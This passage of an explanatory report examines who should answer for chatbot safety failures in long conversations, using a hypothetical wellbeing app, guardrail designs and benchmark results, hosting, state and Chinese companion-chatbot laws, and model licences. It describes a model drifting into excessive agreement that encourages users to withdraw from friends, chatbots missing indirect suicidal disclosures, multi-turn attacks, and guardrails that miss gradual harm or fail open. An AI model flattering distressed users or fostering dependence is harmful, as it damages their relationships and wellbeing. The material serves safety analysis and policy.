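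In the wellbeing app, this places much of the responsibility on the later parties. The base model developer did not choose the warm training examples, write the standing instructions or decide to offer the app to people who might be unwell. It could not read the conversation or stop it. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face makes a related point in Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, saying that safety "increasingly depends on the whole system around a model". The people closest to a use may also understand it best. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues that those doing the work know what AI should do and should be able to shape their models directly, but this argument would be weak if they took no responsibility for the result.

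The main objection to excusing the developer for lacking control during the conversation is that it gave that control away. Before release, it could have changed the training, delayed the model or offered it only through its own servers. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in July 2026 that this loss of control is permanent. A developer that knows this and publishes the weights anyway has made the decision that most affects what it can do later, so it can't treat its lack of control as simply a fact about the technology.

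The dri.es post partly agrees. It accepts that release could be the last moment of meaningful control, but only where a model would make catastrophic harm much easier, and it excludes "ordinary product failure" from that category. This limit is reasonable for the post's main question, which is when governments should block a release. Few people would want a government to ban a model because it becomes too agreeable after 40 replies. But developers can still be responsible for finding and disclosing faults that are far too small to justify a ban. The post itself holds developers responsible for testing and release decisions, so its principle does not shift all responsibility downstream.

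The objection also doesn't make the developer responsible for everything that follows. According to Porter and colleagues, someone is morally to blame only for what they could have foreseen and done differently. A developer could easily foresee that people would fine-tune its model for emotional support, because supportive chatbots are a common product. It could test long conversations with distressed users and publish the results. It could not have known that one company would cut the first messages out of its chats, but it could have warned builders that the model relies on them.

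The base model developer should answer for how the model behaves at release, how well its safety survives ordinary fine-tuning, and for telling others what the developer found. The fine-tuner should answer for how the model it passed on differs from the one it received. In the wellbeing app, the developer would have failed if it had tested only single replies and had not disclosed this, even though it never saw the user's messages. The fine-tuner would have failed if it had sold the model as suitable for supportive conversation without testing it in a long one.

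Some fine-tuners are students or hobbyists who upload a model for free, and a thousand test conversations would be a lot to ask of them. But it takes little effort to write that they have not tested the model in long conversations or with vulnerable users, so that a company that later builds a wellbeing app on it knows the testing still needs to be done.

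## What guardrail vendors and model hosts can and should answer for

A builder who doubts that a model will stay safe in a long conversation can add a guardrail. The wellbeing app's guardrail checked all 80 messages and flagged none. Whether the vendor failed depends on what text the guardrail received, which harms its policy covered and how high the company had set the threshold.

### How a guardrail reaches a verdict

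Llama Guard, Meta's free guardrail, is a language model. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the application sends it a list of forbidden categories, the conversation and an instruction to assess "ONLY THE LAST" message from the user or the chatbot. Llama Guard returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the categories the message violates. A builder can run it on the user's message before the chatbot answers, and again on the reply before the user sees it.

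The standard list has 14 categories, including violent crimes, hate and self-harm. The self-harm category covers content that "enables, encourages, or excuses" self-harm. Agreeing that a user's friends have let her down doesn't fall into any of the 14, so "safe" is the correct verdict under that policy. The company could add a category for encouraging users to withdraw from their friends, but it would first have to recognize the risk.

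Other guardrails return a score. With Shieldstral, which Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes, the builder writes a yes-or-no question, such as whether a message promotes physical violence. The model produces one number for "yes" and one for "no", and a formula turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

score = e^yes ÷ (e^yes + e^no)

If the numbers are 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no", the score is about 0.73. A builder with a threshold of 0.7 would flag the message, and one with 0.8 would let it through. Some rules combine thresholds, such as one in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) that flags a reply if the score reaches 0.91 at any point, or 0.86 at three points in a row.

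Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese developer of the Qwen models, has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context. Strict mode treats this content as unsafe and loose mode treats it as safe. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) scores both modes by F1, which combines the share of harmful messages caught with the share of flags that were correct. Switching the mid-sized version from loose to strict raised its score from 76.3 to 90.8 on one public set of user messages but lowered it from 82.8 to 69.5 on another, so a builder can't assume that the stricter setting is better.

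The guardrail's verdict has no effect until the application acts on it. Lakera's *Screen content for threats*, part of the documentation for a paid service, suggests blocking the exchange, warning the user or alerting staff. The builder also has to decide what happens when a check can't be completed. Apache APISIX, software that can connect an application to Lakera, has a "fail open" setting for replies that break off before it can assemble and scan them. With the setting on, the user receives the unscanned text.

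### How much of the conversation gets checked

The table compares three open guardrails with three paid services. It draws on documentation from Meta, the Qwen Team, Lakera and CrowdStrike, as well as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) and AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*.

| Guardrail | What it can receive | What it assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (open) | The conversation | The last message |
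| Qwen3Guard (open) | The conversation | The latest user message or reply |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (open) | One message or a full chat | Whatever the builder sends |
| Lakera (paid) | The message history | The last exchange, with earlier messages as context |
| CrowdStrike AIDR (paid) | The message history | Optionally, only messages since the chatbot's last reply |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails (paid) | The messages in a request | Entire messages, or the parts the builder marks |

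A paid guardrail doesn't necessarily assess more of the conversation. Lakera explains that it checks only the last exchange so that it flags a threat while the application can still act, and doesn't flag it again on every later call. This makes sense for a malicious instruction in a single message but works less well for gradual harm, where there may be no single message to flag.

Cost is another reason to check less. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI applications, can limit Amazon's guardrail to the latest user message, and its documentation recommends this to save money in long conversations. If the wellbeing app sent the whole history to a guardrail after each of its 80 messages, the guardrail would process 1 + 2 + … + 80 = 3,240 messages, compared with 80 if it checked only the latest message each time. Checking the whole history only after every tenth message would reduce the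 total to 360, but a problem could go undetected for up to nine messages.

### Tests on whole conversations

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four open guardrails on 10,075 conversations. It submitted one exchange at a time and counted a conversation as flagged if the guardrail flagged any exchange in it. The guardrails caught 6 to 63 per cent of the unsafe conversations and wrongly flagged 0.2 to 7.6 per cent of the safe ones, depending on the guardrail and the test set. The 6 per cent figure came from a set that counts an attack as unsafe even if the chatbot finally refused. The lowest detection rate on the other two sets was 9 per cent.

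The researchers' own monitor caught 91 to 98 per cent of unsafe conversations, with false alarms in 3 to 11 per cent of harmless ones. It extracts 15 kinds of fact from the dialogue, such as whether the user has set a harmful goal and whether the chatbot has given real help. It then applies ten fixed rules, six of which link one exchange to the next. On the English version of one test set, these six rules caught another 172 unsafe conversations and added only 14 false alarms. But the monitor performed much better than the guardrails even without them, so linking exchanges explains only part of its advantage. Each alarm also identifies the exchanges that triggered it, which would help a builder investigate.

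*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) tested guardrails on the whole transcript instead. It measured how reliably each one scored harmful conversations above harmless ones, on a scale where guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect guardrail would get 1. Small versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard both scored about 1 on computer-generated conversations. On conversations with human-written attacks, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 but Llama Guard scored only 0.695. Qwen3Guard's result is encouraging, but these conversations had only three user messages each, and the harmful and harmless ones came from different collections, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

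Giving a detector more of the conversation does not always help. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tested a detector that uses a model's internal calculations instead of a separate classifier. On realistic conversations, it distinguished harmful from harmless best when it examined one turn at a time. The researchers also found that a threshold set on artificial conversations wrongly flagged more than 90 per cent of real, harmless ones. A builder that adopts a vendor's threshold without testing it on its own traffic could have the same problem.

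The closest test to the wellbeing app is *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used 258 transcripts of counselling between people. Llama Guard 3 caught 34.3 per cent of the harmful or inappropriate counsellor responses, OpenAI's moderation service 8.6 per cent and Google's ShieldGemma 2.9 per cent.

Even Llama Guard did little better than chance. It caught 34.3 per cent of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 32.5 per cent of harmless ones. The second figure is calculated from its balanced accuracy of 0.509, which is the average of the share of harmful responses caught and the share of harmless ones passed. About 90 per cent of its flags were for "specialized advice", which is a normal part of counselling. A model that the researchers fine-tuned for mental health caught 51 per cent of harmful responses but, by the same calculation, wrongly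 flagged 35 per cent of harmless ones. The exact rates may differ for chatbots, but on these results the wellbeing company has little reason to rely on a general-purpose guardrail.

Cisco also tested gpt-oss-safeguard and reported that attacks over several turns made the larger version misbehave 78.57 per cent of the time and the smaller version 91.84 per cent. But Cisco ran the models as chatbots, which it acknowledges is not their intended use, so its figures don't measure how well the models detect harm in another chatbot's conversations.

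OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) does test them as classifiers. It counted an answer as correct only if the model classified the text correctly under several policies at once. The larger version was right 46.3 per cent of the time and the smaller 43.6 per cent, figures that understate how well the models apply a single policy. The results don't show whether accuracy falls as a conversation gets longer.

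### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate guardrail produces mostly false alarms when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose an app has one million conversations a month and 0.1 per cent of them are harmful. Its guardrail detects 90 per cent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

- Of 1,000 harmful conversations, it flags 900 and misses 100.
- Of 999,000 harmless conversations, it flags 9,990.
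- The share of flags that are correct is 900 ÷ (900 + 9,990), or about 8 per cent.

A detection rate of 90 per cent is optimistic for many guardrails. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that, even on single replies, Llama Guard 4 caught only about 53 per cent of the harmful ones.

Benchmarks understate the problem of false alarms because they contain a much higher share of harmful material than most real traffic. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports that an earlier guardrail for user messages detected 90.5 per cent of harmful messages and wrongly flagged 4.3 per cent of harmless ones, and that 91.8 per cent of its flags were correct. If only 0.1 per cent of messages were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about 2 per cent of its flags would be correct.

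In the example with a million conversations, the builder has 10,890 flags to deal with each month. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 900 hours, or nearly six people working full time. If the app ended every flagged conversation automatically, it would cut off 11 harmless conversations for each harmful one. A small company might therefore raise the threshold. Suppose this reduces false alarms to 0.1 per cent of harmless conversations, but also reduces detection to 60 per cent:

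| Result per million conversations | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 100 | 400 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8% | 38% |

The reviewers now have 85 per cent less work, but the guardrail misses 300 more harmful conversations. The builder is likely to notice the lighter workload much sooner than the missed conversations, which go unnoticed unless somebody complains or checks a sample of unflagged chats. False alarms, by contrast, annoy users and take up staff time, so builders have a constant incentive to make guardrails less sensitive.

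The builder should answer for the extra 300 misses because it chose the higher threshold. No guardrail catches everything, so the original 100 misses don't show that the vendor did anything wrong, unless it had promised better. But the vendor should publish detection and false-alarm rates at several thresholds, so builders can see the tradeoff between them. If the builder kept the vendor's default, the vendor chose the threshold and should share responsibility for it.

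Adding a second check, like raising the threshold, can reduce the reviewers' work. For subjects such as self-harm, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out relevant content and a slower reasoning model to review it. If a second check in the example kept 95 per cent of the correct flags and 5 per cent of the false ones, it would leave 855 correct flags and about 500 false ones, so 63 per cent would be correct. This assumes that the second model can recognise most of the first one's mistakes, which is less likely if both were trained on similar examples. A second check also takes more computing. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16 per cent of total computing in some recent launches.

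The builder can also limit the damage from false alarms. If the wellbeing app responds to a flag by asking how the user is feeling instead of ending the chat, the company can keep the threshold for flagging low.

### What the vendor promises and what it controls

Vendors of open guardrails promise very little. Gpt-oss-safeguard, Qwen3Guard and Shieldstral all come under the Apache 2.0 licence, which excludes warranties and most liability for damages unless the law requires otherwise or the supplier agrees to more in writing. A builder who downloads one and finds that it misses half the harmful conversations would have no claim under the licence.

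The documentation for paid services leaves considerable work to the customer. Lakera's *Guard API Endpoint* tells customers to call the service at every interaction, and recommends including user and session identifiers so that staff can follow up on problems. CrowdStrike's service assumes that it has already analysed all previous turns, so if a builder skips a message to save money, that message may never be checked. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, the page for an open guardrail, likewise calls for testing both the component and the whole system before deployment, and only the builder can test the whole system.

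Instructions like these assign tasks to customers without committing the vendor to a detection rate. A customer with enough bargaining power could ask for a contract that specifies that rate, measured at a stated threshold on conversations of a stated length. It should also ask for notice before an update changes the guardrail's behaviour.

There is a good case for treating guardrail vendors as suppliers of a safety component, like makers of smoke alarms. Customers buy a guardrail for protection, and many can't test it thoroughly, but the vendor can test it once for all of them. The vendor also knows what examples it used in training, and the customer usually doesn't.

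Vendors can reply that they don't control the policy a guardrail applies or where it is placed in a product. OpenAI leaves the policy for gpt-oss-safeguard entirely to the builder, who also decides "how, if at all" to use the verdicts. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper on a competing guardrail, had to write a policy to test gpt-oss-safeguard because the model came without one.

Where a guardrail sits in an application can leave gaps that the vendor cannot close. Amazon's guardrail does not evaluate the results that an application's tools return to the model, so if the wellbeing app used a tool to retrieve notes from earlier chats, the guardrail would not check them. LiteLLM's *Lakera AI* describes a connection that sends the user's messages to Lakera for screening when it runs before the model answers. The builder needs a separate check for the chatbot's replies, and Lakera can't make the builder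 add one.

But many vendors supply a policy. Llama Guard comes with 14 categories, and Lakera applies a default policy if the customer doesn't choose one. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) includes ready-made policies for protecting teenagers. A company with a few employees will often use the policy it is given, just as many cloud customers kept the default settings. The vendor then largely determines the company's policy, even though the company is free to change it.

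A guardrail vendor should answer for any defaults it supplies and for how well its product detects the harms it claims to detect under the conditions it specifies. Those conditions should include the length of the longest conversation it has tested. Some vendors already disclose such limits. Meta tells builders that Llama Guard 4 works best in English, and Mistral lists reliability on longer documents as future work. The builder should answer for its changes to the policy, the threshold it chooses and what it sends to the guardrail.

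If the vendor had marketed its guardrail for wellbeing apps without testing it on long conversations, it would share the blame for missing the problem in the user's 80-message chat. If the vendor had clearly stated that the guardrail judged only the latest message, the company would have known it needed another way to check the whole conversation.

### What a host can do after release

An inference host can still log requests, add filters, suspend customers and replace a faulty model after the developer has lost that control. Partnership on AI recommends that hosts monitor use directly and enforce terms that prohibit harmful uses, with penalties from warnings to ending access and reporting severe cases to the authorities.

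The wellbeing app's host had promised not to read the traffic, which is valuable when people are writing about their marriages. An automated check could examine conversations without employees reading them, but the host would still need permission to run it. With permission, the host could offer whole-conversation checks to every customer, so that each wouldn't have to build its own.

A host would find it harder to choose one policy for all the products it serves. As Mistral points out, the same content can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental health platform. A host can reasonably enforce a few prohibitions everywhere and let builders configure the rest. It should then answer for making its filters work as described and acting on reports of abuse, but not for judging whether each reply suits a product it knows little about.

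When a host replaces a model or changes a filter, it may alter every customer's product after they have tested it, and customers who don't know about the change won't know to test again. Azure's customers were in a similar position when Microsoft installed management software without telling them. Except in an emergency, a host should announce changes in advance and keep the old version available while customers test the new one. It should also tell customers if it runs a compressed version of the model.

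Hosted guardrails can also become unavailable. The *NVIDIA* page on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, lists a guardrail released in June 2026 as not currently available. The guardrail's weights are public, so a builder could run it elsewhere. But if the builder's application continues when a check fails to run, its users could be without a guardrail until somebody notices.

Distribution platforms have less control because they don't run the copies that people download. Partnership on AI accepts that platforms may be unable to monitor these copies, and asks them to act on reports and make dangerous models harder to find. Penalties depend on user accounts, so they work better against people who upload models than people who download them. Tse and colleagues suggest platforms could also check users' identities, but note that the original developer's restrictions often disappear when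 someone uploads a modified version.

Partnership on AI also suggests that platforms could review a model's documentation and safety testing before publishing it. It warns that this could slow open development and make a platform more like a publisher than a neutral service. A less demanding measure would be to require uploaders to disclose the length of the longest conversation they have tested, or that they have tested none.

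## What application builders can and should answer for

The application builder decides what its product is for, who may use it, what the model remembers and when a conversation ends. It therefore can't claim to know little about the product, as a host or guardrail vendor reasonably can about the products its customers build.

### What only the builder knows and controls

The company behind the wellbeing app knows that people open it when they are lonely or can't sleep. Its suppliers can only guess at this, yet it affects what counts as a good reply. An invitation to come back tomorrow is harmless to a language learner but may harm someone who has stopped calling her friends.

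The builder can use standing instructions to tell the model to keep people talking or to encourage them to ring a friend. The builder also chooses which tools to connect. The model could use a list of local therapists to help someone find one, or use notes from earlier chats to bring up that person's divorce every night. Only the builder can arrange for staff to take over when a conversation goes badly.

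Builders in California will also learn more about their users' ages. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the state's Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems to collect a user's age and pass an age bracket to apps. The law then treats the app's developer as knowing the user's age range, but the base model's developer receives no such signal.

### Measures that cover a whole conversation

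A builder can score each session as a whole, combine warning signs across sessions, and match the app's response to the level of risk. A moderate score might lead the app to ask how the user is feeling, and a high score might lead it to alert staff. Li and colleagues' results suggest that such monitoring can work well, but they tested only detection, and whether users are safer depends on how the app responds.

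A break reminder is a message to the user, and if she continues, the model still receives the same conversation history. A reset removes that history, so earlier replies can no longer influence later ones.

*DelusionEval* provides indirect evidence for resets, because models failed to discourage self-harm more often when they received a longer history. If removing the extra messages reversed this increase, a reset would prevent only about a quarter of those failures. It would also delete the user's earlier signs of distress, so the app should carry over a short note about them, similar to OpenAI's safety summaries.

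A builder would do better to limit a conversation by the number of replies than by hours, and to choose the limit from its own tests. If each exchange takes two minutes, the 40 exchanges in the wellbeing app last 80 minutes, so a reminder every three hours, the interval in current California and New York law, would never appear. In Salmani and Lewis's tests, most of the decline came by the sixth reply, or after about 12 minutes at this pace, though their simulated user was pursuing a harmful goal.

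Crisis referral means directing a user to a helpline or other urgent support. It depends on the app recognising a crisis, and the chatbots in *TherapyProbe* missed suicidal thoughts that a simulated user disclosed indirectly. Repeating a helpline number may also do little for someone who ignored it the first time. From 2027, Oregon will require providers to offer "additional intervention", based on clinical best practice, to users who continue to express suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

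Builders need logs to find out whether these measures work, but the messages may be very private. One compromise is to keep scores and referral counts for every session, and the full text only of flagged conversations, for a limited time. But the builder could not then study a gradual failure that its checks had missed.

Before launch, the builder can test the finished product with its instructions, memory and guardrail in place. Even if 100 long simulated conversations produce no serious failures, the true failure rate could still be 3 per cent. A product with that rate would pass the test about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and in an app with 10,000 conversations a month it would produce about 300 serious failures a month. To rule out a rate above 0.3 per cent with the same confidence, the builder would need about 1,000 test conversations without a serious failure.

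### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused the claim.

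Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Rivers awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

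The case is a clear example of a company having to answer for what its chatbot tells a customer. It has limited weight as a precedent because, as Business Law Today notes, it is not a court decision. It also concerned one false statement that anyone could check against a written policy, whereas the wellbeing app's replies went wrong gradually. The decision mentions no outside supplier, so it doesn't settle whether a company in Air Canada's position could recover its loss from one.

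### Laws aimed at whoever runs the conversation

Moffatt had to show afterwards that Air Canada had been careless, but several governments now set duties in advance for companies that offer companion chatbots. Tobey and colleagues counted 12 US states with such laws by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The table compares the main rules in California, New York and China.

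| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who must comply | Main duties during a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state | Crisis protocol; AI notice if users could be misled; break reminders every three hours for known minors |
| New York, Article 47 | In force | Whoever operates or provides an AI companion | Crisis protocol; AI notice at the start and every three hours |
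| China, interim measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | "Providers", without a definition | Intervention in a crisis; no encouragement of dependence; reminders every two hours |
| New York, S. 9051-B | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Whoever provides a covered chatbot | No "unsafe" features for minors or for users whose age the operator has not checked |
| California, Adam's Law | Most duties start on 1 July 2027 | Whoever makes a companion chatbot available, mainly if children may use it | For children, limits on memory and session length, and a crisis protocol |

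SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). The definition excludes customer service bots but doesn't require the maker to have designed the product for companionship, so the wellbeing app would probably qualify.

The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reads "operator" as including any entity that deploys such a chatbot, even if a third party developed it, so a builder using someone else's open weights has the same duties as a company that trained its own model. From July 2027, the builder must also report its crisis referrals each year, without identifying users. The firm expects some operators to need new terms with their vendors to get accurate counts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000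 per violation, whichever is greater.

However, the wellbeing company could comply with SB 243 and still have the same conversation with its user. She is an adult, so the break reminders don't apply. If she never mentions suicide or self-harm, the law doesn't require a crisis referral either.

Adam's Law (SB 1119; full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026) goes further, but only for children. By default, operators that admit children must limit them to an hour per session and two hours a day, and turn off memory between conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that lawmakers named the law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, and that OpenAI supported it.

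For users aged 16 and over, an operator can turn memory on by default if it has effective controls against "degradation of the operator's child safety measures". The law gives limits on multi-turn conversations as one example. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from flattering children excessively, encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support, or suggesting that they need to return often. Much of what went wrong in the wellbeing app was behaviour of this kind, although its user was an adult.

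Adam's Law also repeals SB 243's special duties towards minors. The repeal takes effect in January 2027 and most of the replacements start in July, so for six months California will apparently have no statutory requirement for break reminders.

New York's current law has a narrower definition, under which an AI companion must remember earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters (New York State Senate, *Definitions*, 2025). A builder could fall outside it by leaving out one of these features. The second New York law covers almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, with exceptions such as narrow customer service tools (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, October 2026). Under this law too, the operator is whoever provides the chatbot to the user, regardless of the underlying model.

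The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) lists flattery and sycophancy among the features that operators may not offer minors. It also bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health or personal life that came from an earlier session or is more than 12 hours old. The text has no exception for safety, so read literally, it would stop an app from using a note that a teenager had mentioned suicide the previous evening. California's definition of memory, by contrast, excludes information needed to keep a child safe. New York's attorney general can issue rules under the new law and should use them to address this gap.

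China's measures come closest to describing the wellbeing app's failure, and they protect adults too. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover public services that imitate a person's character to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Providers may not cater to users so much that it creates dependence and damages real relationships. If a user appears likely to attempt suicide, the provider must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

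The measures also restrict sharing users' conversations with third parties unless the user explicitly agrees or the law provides otherwise. A Chinese builder that sends messages to an outside host or guardrail vendor may therefore need its users' consent. Fines for violations that harm someone's life or health can reach 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, which is little for a large company.

The final measures cover a Chinese builder that offers such a service on somebody else's open model, because the builder provides the service to the public. It is less certain whether they cover the model's developer. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services and Its Achievement*, point out that the measures dropped the draft's definition of a provider and don't distinguish the company serving users from the one supplying the model.

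### The argument from sight of the conversation

A gradual failure is easiest to recognise by reading the messages in order. The builder can do this during the conversation, and can change the instructions, end the session or bring in a person. This is the main reason to hold the builder accountable for multi-turn safety.

Dong and Wang make a similar argument for Chinese law. They note that the direct provider controls the interface and the relationship with the user, while the supplier of a general model may not know how others will use it. They add that the direct provider earns money when users stay longer or pay more. A builder with this incentive may be slow to notice users' dependence, so a legal duty is more useful than relying on the builder's judgement.

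But the builder isn't always the only company with access to the conversations, since an inference host receives the text too. Reading them also doesn't explain why the model behaved as it did. The wellbeing company could have read all 80 messages without learning that the fine-tuner had seen the same problem in its own tests.

An app that runs a small model on the user's phone and uploads nothing offers excellent privacy, but the company cannot review conversations. This does not excuse the builder, because it chose the design, just as a developer chooses to publish its weights. It can still limit the length of chats, run automatic checks on the phone and test more thoroughly before launch.

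The builder should answer for monitoring conversations, or for making them safe enough without monitoring, and for responding when something goes wrong. These duties don't make the builder responsible for a fault that a supplier knew about and concealed, and people harmed by a chatbot may be able to sue its suppliers too.

### Can a small builder do this?

A company with a few employees can't inspect the training data or repeat the developer's tests, and may have nobody qualified to interpret the results. If it is still accountable for the whole conversation, it may be blamed for other companies' mistakes.

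This objection applies more to evaluating a model than to testing a product. The wellbeing company doesn't need the training data to find out whether its app still suggests outside help after 40 replies. It could generate 100 simulated conversations automatically, and reading them at 15 minutes each would take 25 hours. Most companies that want to offer emotional support can spare that time. But this test would miss rare failures and any dependence that develops over months, so the company would still need information from its suppliers.

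Lawmakers have given small builders only limited relief. Adam's Law exempts operators with annual revenue below $500 million from independent audits until 2032, but they still have to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. Replacing the base model would count as a substantial modification if it materially changed how the chatbot performs. An operator that relies only on public benchmarks must explain why. Connecticut's law may be harder to follow. Tobey and colleagues report that it will forbid offering minors a companion bot that is foreseeably "capable of" certain harmful interactions, and a small builder may struggle to find out what its model can do.

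Arguably, a company that cannot run a product safely should use a managed service, though how much this helps depends on what work the company hands over. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the industry coalition CoSAI, divides responsibility for AI by type of service, as cloud computing does. On a managed AI platform, the provider runs the model and supplies basic guardrails, but the customer still designs the application and its safety systems. The provider takes over that design work only when it supplies a finished application.

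The wellbeing company would therefore still have to follow its users' conversations if it rented a model from a host. To avoid that, it would have to offer another company's finished chatbot, and in California it could still be the operator. Maor (2026) says in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that lower costs, data privacy and greater control attract companies to open weights, and the wellbeing company would also give up some of these benefits. A managed model is not necessarily safer either, since Cisco's attacks often succeeded against closed models as well.

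A small company can also limit its product to what it can test. If it has tested conversations of only up to 20 exchanges, it can end chats there. It can leave out memory and avoid presenting the app as a source of emotional support. These limits may make the app less appealing, but a company that can't check long, intimate conversations has little justification for encouraging them.

### When there is no builder

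A person can download a model and talk to it on a laptop with no application builder, host or guardrail involved. California's laws apply to someone who makes a chatbot available to a user, so a person who sets up a model for their own use seems to fall outside them. China's measures cover only services offered to the public. A company that distributes a ready-made chat program for home use might count as an operator in California, depending on how much of the chatbot it supplies.

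Someone running a model at home can see every message and change every setting, but may also be the one in distress. A person who has been talking to a model for hours about a failed marriage is in a poor position to notice that its replies are getting worse. Any protection has to come from the model's training or from the default settings of the program that runs it.

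## What licences, use policies and model cards pass down the chain

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whether to run at home or to build into a product, depends on the documents that come with it. A model card describes the model and how its developer tested it. An acceptable use policy lists the uses the developer forbids. A licence permits people to use, change and share the model under certain conditions.

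The company behind the wellbeing app could learn from a model card that nobody had tested the model in conversations longer than 20 turns, but the card would not oblige it to run those tests. A use policy could forbid medical advice, but it binds the company only if the company has agreed to it or the licence includes it. A licence can bind the company and everyone who gets the model from the company, but most open-weight licences contain little about safety.

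### What the terms require

The most common licences for open-weight models, Apache 2.0 and MIT, were written for ordinary software. They let anyone use, change and sell the work for any purpose. People who pass it on have to keep the copyright and licence notices, and Apache also requires them to mark the files they have changed. Neither licence requires anyone to add safeguards. Both provide the work "as is", without a warranty.

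Mistral AI's 2025 documentation page *Model weights* said that Apache 2.0 permits use "without any constraints". It also said that Mistral's open models were "not tuned for safety", because the company wanted users to develop moderation for their own purposes. The licence contains no such warning, so a builder who read only the licence would not have known this.

Other developers write their own terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the use policies for Llama 4, Gemma, DeepSeek, Qwen and the image generator Stable Diffusion. All five forbid harmful, unlawful and deceptive uses but differ in what else they cover.

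Meta's policy for Llama 4, which is part of its community licence, also requires builders to tell users about known dangers of their product. If the wellbeing company had known that its app became too reassuring late in a conversation, it would have had to warn users. But a company that has never tested a long conversation has no known danger to disclose, so this rule gives builders no reason to test. Meta's newest open-weight model comes under a different licence, the "Muse Model License", which lets many developers use the model for free, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

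Stable Diffusion uses OpenRAIL-M, one of the responsible AI licences. These give broad permission, as open-source licences do, but forbid certain uses. Stable Diffusion's licence forbids using the model to give medical advice, among other uses. Everyone who passes the model on has to include the same restrictions in their own terms.

The terms for Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026, come closest to a duty to add safeguards. *Amazon Ergo* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, reports that anyone using the model for consequential decisions in medicine, lending, employment or law must provide human oversight, run tests and inform the people who use the product. AWS has a similar rule for customers of its hosted AI services. Ergo's policy also forbids deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards, and Amazon does not intend the model for people under 18. The wellbeing company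 could argue that the oversight rule doesn't apply because a chat about a failed marriage isn't a medical decision.

By contrast, the main restrictions in two other recent licences protect the developer's business. Mistral Large 4 has an adapted MIT licence. According to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), companies that sell access to hosted models need a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use, while ordinary products face no further conditions. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, requires hosts to sign a separate agreement if their corporate group has revenue above $20 million, and asks the makers of very large products to display the model's name.

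Even Mistral's hosting rule could affect a chatbot. It applies where customers have "meaningful control over the inputs", a phrase the licence doesn't define. Users of a wellbeing app can type anything, so KIberblick's advice to ask Mistral first would be sensible.

| Terms | Restrictions on use | Duties when passing the model on | Duty to add safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0, MIT | None | Keep notices; under Apache, mark changed files | None |
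| Llama 4 community licence | Harm, lawbreaking, deception and others | Include the licence | Tell users about known dangers |
| OpenRAIL-M (Stable Diffusion) | The same three, plus medical and legal uses, among others | Impose the same restrictions | None |
| Gemma terms | The same three, plus sexually explicit content | Impose the same restrictions | None |
| DeepSeek licence agreement | The same three, plus military use, among others | Impose the same restrictions | None |
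| Qwen: Apache 2.0 and a separate policy | None in the licence; the policy covers high-risk uses and protection of minors, among others | As for Apache | None in the licence |
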